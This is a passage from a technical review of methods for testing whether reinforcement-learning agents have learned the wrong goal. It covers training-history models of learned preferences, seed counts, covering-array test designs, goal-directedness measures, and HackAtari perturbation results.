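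Agents also retained values they had learned early. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it had also learned to value crosses. Across all two-stage agents without distractors, features that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in matched agents that had never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training mattered for such pairs, but the researchers saw no strong effect when the goals had no features in common.

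### Latent policy gradients

The researchers wanted to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, imitates training with a handful of numbers in place of the agent's 4.8 million weights. (PPO belongs to the family of policy gradient algorithms.)

The method describes an object by a list of ten features, $\phi$, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else. A second list of ten numbers, $w$, represents what the agent has learned so far. These are the latent variables. The saliency matrix $S$ converts them into values for the features, so the value of an object is

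$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w.$$

A large diagonal entry of $S$ means the agent learns the corresponding feature quickly. The off-diagonal entries let training on one feature change the value of another, for instance when two shapes look alike.

Values turn into choices by a standard formula. If the objects on offer have values $v_A$ and $v_B$, and doing neither has value 0, then

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A} + e^{v_B} + 1}.$$

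To imitate training, the method increases the chance that the agent reaches the goal $\phi^{(g)}$, with a bonus of size $\tau$ for keeping some randomness in its choices. Without a distractor, each small step changes $w$ in proportion to

$$(1 - \tau v^g)\,\sigma(v^g)\,(1 - \sigma(v^g))\; S^T \phi^{(g)},$$

where $v^g$ is the goal's current value and $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ is the chance of reaching it. The last factor gives the direction of the step, which never changes during a stage. The first factor shrinks to zero as the goal's value approaches $1/\tau$, and there learning stops. If $w_0$ is the starting point, the end point is

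$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi^{(g)} \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^T \phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}\, S^T \phi^{(g)}.$$

The numerator is the value the goal still lacks. The settings of $w$ that give the goal exactly the value $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, and training moves $w$ to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection. A second stage of training is another projection, starting from where the first one ended.

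In a simple case, $S$ is diagonal, with a saliency of 2 for every shape and 1 for every colour, the starting weights are zero, and $1/\tau = 4$. When the agent trains on a red cross, the direction $S^T\phi^{(g)}$ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, so its squared length is $1 + 4 = 5$. The goal's value starts at 0 and must rise to 4, so $w$ moves by $4/5 = 0.8$ times this direction, to 0.8 for red and 1.6 for cross. Multiplying by $S$ again gives red a value of 0.8 and cross a value of 3.2.

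A blue cross is worth 3.2 and a red ring 0.8, which together make the required 4. When the agent goes to one of the two, it picks the blue cross with probability $\sigma(3.2 - 0.8)$, or about 92 per cent. A saliency ratio of 2 to 1 produces a value ratio of 4 to 1 because saliency enters twice, once when the agent learns a feature and once when it values an object.

The same arithmetic reproduces the effects of training history.

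| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.44 | 2.56 | 3.2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.44 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| Blue ring, then red cross | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 0.8 when the second stage begins, because it is red. That leaves only 3.2 of the 4 to learn, so the cross gains less value than it would from scratch, while red's value rises further. The ring keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. In the last row, the two goals share no feature, so the first stage doesn't affect what the agent learns in the second.

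The researchers fitted $S$ to the agents' choices, along with $\tau$ and one common starting value for $w$, for a total of 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. Among the features that appeared in training, the fitted strengths (the diagonal of $SS^T$) were 8.9 for the cross, about 6.1 each for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. The diamond is weaker than red, which is consistent with the behaviour of the agent trained on the red diamond.

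The model predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71 per cent of clear cases, or 79.03 per cent when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The main measure of error, the distance between predicted and observed probabilities, was 0.368 for uniform guessing and 0.151 for the model. Fitting separate feature values to each agent's observed choices gave an error of 0.125, but this takes 2,980 numbers and does not predict anything from training. The model therefore closes almost 90 per cent of the gap between guessing and that fit.

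In a more demanding test, the model was fitted only to agents with one training stage and then used to predict agents with two. The model's error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

Removing everything before the last training stage from the model raised its error on the full data from 0.151 to 0.204. Keeping all the stages but ignoring their order raised it only to 0.153. The predictions therefore depended much more on what an agent had trained on than on the order of that training. Order has a real effect for particular pairs of goals, but the researchers conclude that such effects account for a small part of the overall variation and that the model may not capture them fully.

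### Why the studies disagree

Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more than shape, but in the 2026 experiments shape usually mattered more. The images may explain the difference. An object in the 2026 mazes filled a square of 16×16 pixels, whereas an object in the yellow-line maze was often only a few pixels in all, so its agent had much less shape to learn from.

The colours also differed. Red, green and blue each used a separate channel in the 2026 mazes, whereas yellow and red share one. The original test made the agent choose between a shape and a colour that overlapped with it in one channel, and the outcome depended on which channel the agent used.

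The 2026 researchers attribute their agents' preference for shape to the biases of convolutional networks, the standard type for images. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) supports this explanation. It found that image classifiers, given an object and a choice between a shape match and a colour match, chose the shape match more often. But the agents in the yellow-line maze also had convolutional networks, so this type of network doesn't guarantee a preference for shape.

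Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) compared three types of network on simple images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. All three, including a convolutional one, relied far more on colour than on any other cue. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied most on scale, ahead of shape.

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence on the role of training. The researchers put a reinforcement learning agent in a room with two objects and rewarded it for bumping into the one that matched a word. In training, an invented word such as "dax" always referred to a black pencil. At test, the agent was given the word "dax" and had to choose between an object of the same shape and one of the same colour, such as a blue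 pencil and a black fork.

An agent that had also learned eight shape words and eight colour words chose by colour. The researchers had to train the same network on 20 shape words and no colour words to get a clear preference for shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent favours colour after balanced training because colour is directly present in the pixels, while the network has to compute shape from them. They think the classifiers studied by Ritter and colleagues favoured shape because they were trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many more categories based on shape than on colour.

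This can't be the whole explanation for the 2026 mazes, where each goal had one colour and one shape and the reward favoured neither. Strong shapes such as the cross, weak colours such as black, and larger images are more likely explanations. No study has varied these one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

The test objects can matter as much as the training. Ritter and colleagues tested the same kind of classifier on two sets of photographs. It chose the shape match 68 per cent of the time in one set and 97 per cent in the other. It preferred shape in both, but the measured strength of that preference differed greatly between them.

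### What one seed is worth

The 89 per cent figure comes from 102 episodes with one agent, so it doesn't show how often the training procedure produces such agents. The same limit applies to the 114 runs through the passable wall. But Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, and most agents in the larger replication also preferred the gem to the red line. With a green line, the same number of seeds would probably have given a mixed result.

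Testers need more seeds to find rarer behaviours. If a procedure produces two kinds of agent equally often, the chance that five seeds all give the same kind is 1 in 16, so a handful of seeds will usually reveal the split. But if only one agent in 500 shows a behaviour, a tester with ten seeds has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 1,500 seeds for a 95 per cent chance. This also affects the test-and-randomize loop, because each round of retraining draws a new agent.

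The 2026 researchers trained each of their agents with a single seed. They argue that the many related training histories partly make up for this. That is reasonable for their broad findings, such as the persistence of early values, which is averaged over many pairs of histories. The evidence for the ranking of individual features is weaker. Only three colours appeared in training, so the average for crosses among agents with one stage and no distractor comes from at most three agents. The comparison between the red cross and the red diamond uses one agent for each.

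*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that changing only the seed could produce image models that did equally well on ordinary test data but differed substantially on corrupted images. The maze agents' choice of colour channel is a similar case.

Ritter and colleagues also found that shape preference varied between seeds. Across 15 seeds with almost identical accuracy, it averaged 62.8 per cent on the first set of photographs, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. That set has only 50 test cases, so 4.9 points is two or three cases. The maze agents are much stronger evidence that seeds can change a preference, because they had 1,000 levels each and the preference reversed outright between some seeds.

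More recent evidence from language models is more reassuring, at least about skill. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs and found that accuracy on standard tasks was generally consistent across seeds for models of the same size. Only two runs stood out, and someone monitoring the training could have spotted both from sudden jumps in their loss. But a tester gets no such warning when two agents earn the same reward by using different colour channels.

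## How should held-out combinations of factors be chosen?

Most of the tests so far changed one factor and left the others at their training values. Such tests can't detect interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. The table gives invented success rates for two agents that learned to reach a yellow goal in a familiar corner.

| Goal at test | Agent A | Agent B |
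|---|---|---|
| Yellow, familiar position | 95% | 95% |
| Red, familiar position | 45% | 45% |
| Yellow, new position | 60% | 60% |
| Red, new position | 60% | 10% |

A tester who changes one factor at a time fills in only the first three rows and sees no difference between the agents. But agent A responds to colour only when the position is familiar, while the colour change costs agent B 50 points wherever the goal is. Write $s_{pc}$ for the success rate, with $p$ and $c$ equal to 0 for a familiar position or colour and 1 for a new one. The size of the interaction is

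$$I = (s_{00} - s_{01}) - (s_{10} - s_{11}),$$

which is 50 points for agent A and 0 for agent B. A tester who moved the goal first and only then swapped colours would conclude that agent A ignores colour.

The test-and-randomize loop can miss backup cues when it changes one factor at a time. Suppose an agent can find the goal by either colour or position alone. It passes when the tester changes only one of them, so neither factor gets randomized, even though the agent fails when both change.

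### Nine combinations or eighty-one

Take four factors with three values each. A full factorial design tests all $3^4 = 81$ combinations. Changing one factor at a time takes nine: the baseline and two alternatives for each factor. A pairwise covering array also takes nine, but it includes every pair of values from different factors at least once. This is one such array:

| Position | Colour | Shape | Background |
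|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Yellow | Line | Black |
| Corner | Red | Gem | Grey |
| Corner | Blue | Ring | Brick |
| Centre | Yellow | Gem | Brick |
| Centre | Red | Ring | Black |
| Centre | Blue | Line | Grey |
| Side branch | Yellow | Ring | Grey |
| Side branch | Red | Line | Brick |
| Side branch | Blue | Gem | Black |

Covering every pair of values takes at least nine rows, because any two of these factors have nine pairs and each row contains only one of them. The designs compare as follows.

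| Design | Combinations tested | Pairs covered, of 54 | Triples covered, of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 9 | 30 | 28 |
| Pairwise array | 9 | 54 | 36 |
| Three-way array | 27 | 54 | 108 |
| Full factorial | 81 | 54 | 108 |

The nine rows of the pairwise array omit two thirds of the triples, including red rings in a side branch. An agent that fails only on that triple would pass all nine rows.

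The nine rows also can't show which pair of values caused a failure. If the agent fails on the red line in the side branch with a brick background, any of six pairs or four single values could be the cause, and none of those pairs occurs in another row. Nine averages are just enough to estimate an overall mean and the separate effects of four factors ($1 + 4 \times 2 = 9$), which leaves none for estimating interactions. And if brick backgrounds make the agent fail every time, three of the nine rows give no information about the other factors. The array is therefore best used as a screen. After a failure, the tester can run all nine combinations of two suspected factors with the others held fixed.

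The case for covering only pairs of factors comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, reports that most software failures depend on one or two parameters and nearly all on six or fewer. This pattern may not hold for a learned policy, because a neural network mixes all its inputs at every step. Even for software, a covering array guarantees coverage only of combinations up to the chosen size. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that testers therefore typically use covering arrays alongside other methods, such as random tests.

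### New values and new combinations

A test can give an agent a factor value it never saw in training, such as a purple goal, or familiar values in a new combination. Failure on a new value is hard to interpret because the agent may not recognise the value, may lack the skill to deal with it, or may have learned a goal that doesn't cover it. Failure on a new combination is more direct evidence of what the agent learned, because it has already handled each value separately.

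Suppose red goals were always on the left in training and blue goals always on the right. A test with a red goal on the right pairs a familiar colour with a familiar position in a new combination. An agent that still goes left has probably used colour to decide where to go, though a network that had learned to recognise red only on the left might also go left.

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), which simulates a three-fingered robot that moves blocks, withholds values of each factor. Each factor has two separate ranges, A and B. Floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in A and from 0.6 to 0.8 in B. A tester can train an agent in A and then move one or all of the factors to B. If every factor moves at once, the values and their combinations are all new, so a drop in score could come from any of them. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a test suite for robot models, also has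 a condition that applies all its perturbations together.

Ahmed and colleagues ran 12 test conditions, with 200 episodes for each of five seeds. Agents trained to push a block to one fixed goal coped with new starting positions for the block but not with new goal positions and orientations. According to the researchers, the agents had pushed the block all over the floor while learning, so the new starting positions were already familiar. A tester should therefore judge novelty by what the agent experienced as well as by the training settings. Agents trained with every factor varying at once learned no useful skill, so there was no skill to test on new combinations.

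To withhold a pair of values, the designer has to remove every training combination that contains it and keep each value in several other pairings. In the example with 81 combinations, this means removing all nine that contain a red ring. Withholding the nine rows of the covering array instead is a much weaker test, because an agent trained on the remaining 72 combinations has still seen every pair and every triple. Each pair occurs in nine of the 81 combinations, and the array removes only one of them. Each triple occurs in three, and the array removes at most one. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues describe ways to measure what share of combinations a set of software tests covers, and the same count on the training levels would show whether they still contain a pair that was meant to be withheld.

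At the other extreme, each value appears in only one pairing. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, collected their first robot demonstrations this way, along the diagonal of a grid of object textures and geometries. Every value is then familiar, but texture and geometry are as confounded as colour and shape were for the yellow line. According to *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026), seeing each value once can be enough if the factors affect the correct action independently and the policy is built to combine their separate effects. The number of training tasks then grows with the total number of values (12 in the example) rather than the number of possible combinations (81). Ordinary agents lack this built-in structure, so testers have to measure how well the agents recombine familiar values.

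### Agents tested on withheld pairings

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained reinforcement learning agents to follow instructions such as "find a red ball". Each instruction referred to one of two objects, and the other had the same colour or shape, so the agent needed both words. Training included instructions for 96 of the 100 pairings of ten colours with ten shapes, leaving out red and green hats and red and green ice lollies. On those four pairings, the agents chose correctly 97 per cent of the time in a three-dimensional room and 91 per cent in a flat grid world.

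This withholds little, since the agents still practised finding red objects in eight other shapes. In a separate grid-world task, agents trained on only half the colour and shape combinations still scored well above chance on the other half, with or without instructions in words.

Combining a familiar action with a familiar object was harder. The agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and at test they had to put the other seven there. They succeeded 63 per cent of the time in the three-dimensional room and 40 per cent in the grid world. In a similar task, an agent that had practised putting about 20 objects succeeded with new ones more than 90 per cent of the time.

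The clearest failure involved the word "not". The agents learned to find many objects by name, but practised instructions such as "find not a box" with only some of those names. The test combined "not" with the remaining names.

| Objects practised with "not" | Success with other familiar objects |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

The room held two objects, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The agents that had practised with six objects scored lower because they tended to go to the object they should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects they had practised with. A score below chance is more informative than one at chance because it shows that the agent was following some other rule.

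### Several changes at once

Recent studies of combined changes mostly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these models learned largely by imitating demonstrations, so their failures may differ from those of agents trained on reward.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model under six kinds of perturbation, singly and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. The table shows three of the pairs and uses the model's 97.1 per cent success rate on unaltered tasks as the baseline. One prediction for each pair multiplies the shares of baseline success that remain after each change alone, and the other adds up the percentage points lost to each.

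| Changes | Success with each alone | Predicted by multiplying | Predicted by adding losses | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.75%, 57.30% | 50.6% | 46.0% | 37.70% |
| Background and lighting | 85.75%, 82.10% | 72.5% | 70.8% | 67.10% |
| Robot's starting pose and camera | 39.10%, 57.30% | 23.1% | −0.7% | 19.05% |

Fei and colleagues measure the gap in a way that amounts to

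$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}s_{11} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11})^2},$$

where 1 now means that a perturbation is present. It is negative when the model does worse than the multiplying rule predicts. This was so for all 15 pairs, and the gap was statistically significant for 12. They conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable", which is a lot to infer from one model. The result also depends on the scale. In the last row, the model did worse than the multiplying rule predicts but much better than the adding rule, which gives an impossible negative rate. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

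*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on larger combinations. It first tried 268 settings one at a time on two of the models, then used the results to build and screen combinations. On a scale where 100 means that a model kept all its unperturbed performance, the average score was 16.5 with two control perturbations, 8.5 with four factors from two categories and 2.9 with eight factors from three categories.

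These averages probably overstate the damage from a typical combination, because the researchers picked the ones that hurt both test models most without reducing both models' performance to zero. The number of factors also doubled at each step, so the decline alone is not evidence that the factors interact. Because the researchers chose each setting for the harm it did by itself, they could have missed settings that are harmless alone but harmful together, as with backup cues.

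The results show that a single combination is a poor basis for ranking models. X-VLA had the best score under the control perturbations (52.4) but scored only 3.5 and 0.9 under the other two combinations.

### Episodes, seeds and matched levels

Measuring an interaction takes more episodes than measuring a single effect, because the estimate combines four success rates, each with its own error. With $n$ independent episodes for each rate, the standard error of $I$ is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 14 percentage points for 50 episodes, 7 for 200 and about 2 for 2,000. To measure an interaction to within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 400 episodes in each of the four conditions.

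The number of seeds also affects whether an experiment can detect a difference. The 97 and 91 per cent in the colour and shape task are each averages over five seeds, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. With the same spread between seeds, an experiment would need nearly 20 agents in each environment for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For interactions, it is best to calculate $I$ separately for each agent and compare the results across seeds.

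Running every combination in the same set of mazes, with the same walls and starting point, removes much of the remaining noise because hard mazes then affect all conditions equally. Xiao, Ye and colleagues gave all their models the same initial states and random seeds. The tester should choose goal positions that are equally far from the start, so that moving the goal doesn't change the length of the route.

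A change also has to reach the agent's input. Xiao, Ye and colleagues kept a setting only if it had the intended effect, left the task possible and did not alter the goal. They checked each visible change by eye, comparing images from before and after it. If an agent has several inputs, the tester should check each one. Several of the models in *LIBERO-Plus* seemed robust to changes in lighting. Fei and colleagues attribute this largely to a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view hardly changed. When they blacked out the main camera, three of these models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials.

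Testers should make these checks for each combination, because a black goal and a black background may each be fine alone but together make the goal invisible. If one pair is unusable, deleting its row from the covering array would also remove the only test of five other pairs. Testers should instead build a new array that excludes the unusable pair, though it may need more than nine rows.

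## When a perturbed agent fails, is its goal wrong or its skill broken?

A success rate measures how often an agent fails but not how it fails, whether the rate comes from one change or a whole grid of combinations. Suppose an agent that almost always reached the coin in training reaches it in only 40 per cent of altered levels. Its score would be the same whether it ran past the coin to the end wall in the remaining levels or fell into a pit.

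Wrong goals and broken skills need different remedies. An agent with the wrong goal needs training on distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy reduces its reward. An agent that falls into pits needs practice with pits, and the coin can stay in its usual place. Langosco and colleagues argue that the risks also differ, because an agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its skills causes only accidents.

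### Agents and devices

To draw the line formally, Langosco and colleagues use a method that Laurent Orseau and two colleagues published in 2018. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of an agent's moves through a level. On the first, the moves come from an agent pursuing some goal. On the second, they come from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into moves without aiming at anything. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the method takes a weighted average over them:

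$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over possible goals and $d$ over possible devices. The weights $\eta$, called priors, represent how plausible the tester finds each goal or device before seeing any behaviour. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the changed environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its trajectories. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal, so the tester can also use it to guess which goal the agent is pursuing.

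Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20×20 gridworld with four possible moves. Every accessible square counted as a possible goal, with equal weight. A device was a small lookup table that had one move for each kind of square ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and had no other input. Agents and devices could also slip and move at random, and the calculation averaged over all slip rates from 0 to 1.

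The researchers constructed four kinds of path by rule, each to imitate one kind of behaviour, and used no trained agents. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits the path better.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
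| Start moved, random steps (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path in the third row imitates an agent that memorised one route. The agent wanders at random for 50 steps, and if it crosses the old route, it follows that route to the goal.

In the second row, the gap of 15.9 makes the agent explanation about 8 million times as likely as the device explanation. In the third row, the device explanation fits only slightly better, and neither explanation predicts the path better than chance, since fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$. The first two rows come from the same policy heading for the same square. They differ only in reward, so the definition needs its second condition, low reward, as much as its first.

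A small calculation shows how much the priors matter. In a grid with 400 possible goals, an agent moves right ten times across open floor and ends at a wall. About one goal fits all ten moves, and it has a weight of 1/400. But a quarter of all lookup tables contain the entry "if the square ahead is empty, go right". The allowance for slips is the same for both explanations, so the odds favor the device explanation by about 100 to 1.

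On this setup, a policy of steadily running right counts as a device, which is awkward because "go right" is the best-known example of a misgeneralized goal. The CoinRun agent also jumps over pits and avoids enemies. A table with four entries can't do that, though a larger one might. Langosco and colleagues applied the test only to the gridworld. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit the division into agents and devices.

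Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that "low reward" has no definition either. Whether a reward counts as low can depend on what it is compared with. An agent that runs past the coin earns 0 where the best possible policy earns 10, so its reward is low compared with the optimum. But a level with no agent in it also yields 0, so by that comparison the agent did no harm. Marklund and colleagues prefer the second comparison, because an agent that falls short of the optimum may still be beneficial. They also warn against comparing with a random policy's score, since random actions are harmless in some environments and ruinous in others. Their concern is catastrophes, though, and a tester who only wants to know whether the agent pursued the coin can use regret, the shortfall from the optimum, together with the invisible-coin baseline.

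### Measuring goal-directedness

A later measure avoids the need for a list of devices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a goal with utility function $U$, they define maximum entropy goal-directedness as

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

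The expectation is over the agent's own behaviour, $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model policy that favours actions with higher expected utility. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly it does so, from random choice at $\beta = 0$ towards perfect play as $\beta$ grows. Using the best-fitting $\beta$ allows for agents that pursue the goal imperfectly.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally often. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 80 per cent. The average log probability of the model's predictions is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

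The measure is useful for perturbation tests when testers use it to compare two goals. Suppose the cheese was always on the left in training, and the tester now puts it on either side equally often.

| Behaviour at test | Score for "reach the cheese" | Score for "reach the left side" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes either way at random | 0 | 0 |

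In training, the first two mice would have scored 0.69 for both goals. The third mouse shows no sign of pursuing either goal, as expected if its skill is broken, but it could also be pursuing a goal that neither column measures.

One weakness of the score is that it compares the goal hypothesis only with chance. A mouse that turns left out of habit gets the same 0.69 as one that wants to be on the left. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so a tester should describe goals as outcomes and list them in advance. They also warn that the score holds only for the situations observed. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after the situation changes. A perturbation test is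 one such intervention.

Their experiments in CliffWorld, a small windy gridworld, show two further reasons for a low score. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero, so a less skilled agent looks less goal-directed than a more skilled one with the same goal. When they enlarged the target area, even an optimal policy scored lower for the true reward, because more policies would have succeeded by accident.

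The first of these effects is the main complaint in Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They argue that such measures mix up what an agent can do with what it tries to do, and they propose

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the agent's return and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the return it would get by making full use of its own capabilities. A clumsy agent can therefore score 1 if it does its best, and a score above 1 means that the tester has underestimated what it can do.

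To estimate $R_{\text{capable}}$, the researchers split a task into parts. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. In tests from March and April 2025, most of the eight models did worse than their simulated builders, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task.

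A tester of game-playing agents can borrow the method by checking separately whether the agent can still cross a pit, get past an enemy, or find its way around a new wall in the altered level. If it can do all of these and still misses the coin, lack of skill is a poor explanation. But a low GD shows only that the agent didn't use all its skills to get the coin, not whether it used them for something else.

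This check matters because changing a level's layout can also make it harder. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the share of optimal moves fell as grids grew larger and obstacles denser, although the task stayed the same. Treating that share as a measure of the agent's commitment to its goal would mistake the added difficulty for a change of goal.

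Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They point out that if a maze contains no cheese, wandering is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues give this case a score of zero, but zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so it can't show whether the mouse lacks the goal or only the opportunity to pursue it. Testers can avoid this problem by using only levels in which the agent's choices affect the outcome.

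Their other objection is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or anything that stops hunger, and every attempt to be more precise creates new alternatives. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That rules out identifying a single correct goal for an agent, but a tester can still ask which of two named goals better predicts the agent's route in a particular level. The CoinRun test with the passable wall answered a question of this kind.

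### Making the game easier

A tester can also simplify the game to try to make skill irrelevant instead of measuring it, as Blüml and colleagues did with HackAtari. Their leading example is Pong. In their "lazy enemy" version, the program holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball travels towards the agent, by repeatedly resetting the paddle to its previous height. The ball and the agent's paddle work as before.

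A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. The PPO agents' score fell from 18 to −15 and the DQN agents' from 19 to −15, and three of the other four types had similarly large drops. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, which is within the margin of error. The shortcut is therefore common among standard agents but not universal.

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online, at least eight for each game. The paper gives the total as 128 in one place and 134 in another. People did worse in two of the altered games. Ms. Pac-Man had a new maze, and in Bank Heist police cars now chased the player all the time. Neither change clearly made the game simpler. Everyone also played the altered game last, after about half an hour on the original, so practice probably accounts for some of the improvement in the other 13.

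People are also an imperfect guide to what is easy for an agent. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) included a better control in *HackAtari*, an earlier paper on the same suite. They trained new PPO agents directly on the altered games. The table shows four of their results. The human averages come from as few as three players.

| Game and change | PPO on original | Same agents on altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
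|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In Pong, the new agents did slightly better than the old ones had done on the original game. The altered game is therefore well within reach of this kind of agent, and the old agents failed because they depended on the opponent's movements. (Even after their collapse they played about as well as the people did, who were poor at both versions.)

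In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, however, the new agents also scored 0, so the old agents' zeros are not evidence of a shortcut. The changes made these games safer, which helps a person who already knows where to go, but did not make them easier to learn. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who has to climb to her joey and also earns points by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, an untrained agent, which moves at random, rarely earns any points to learn from. When Delfosse and colleagues also let the agent start on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, it learned to reach the joey.

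The original Kangaroo agents also illustrate a third kind of failure, which comes from the reward. They punched monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, and Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earned 4.5 times as many points. The agents did what they were rewarded for, so neither their skill nor their learned goal is at fault. If the designer wanted a rescue, the reward is wrong, and adding more varied levels with the same reward would not correct it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent scores badly on the training reward because it pursues something else.

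These distinctions affect how to interpret IMPALA's loss of more than half its score in 10 of 15 games. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys took away a major source of points, and the score dropped from 6,244 to 0. In Boxing, recolouring the player may have made it unrecognisable to the agent, and the score dropped from 94 to −3. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new maze required a new route, and the score dropped from 3,652 to 631. All three agents relied on something that changed, but these scores don't show that any of them was pursuing a different goal.

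Some agents in the suite receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Blüml and colleagues report that colour changes have very little effect on these agents, which suggests that the image-based agents struggle with new colours because they have trouble recognising objects. Most of the object-based agents still do worse when the gameplay changes.

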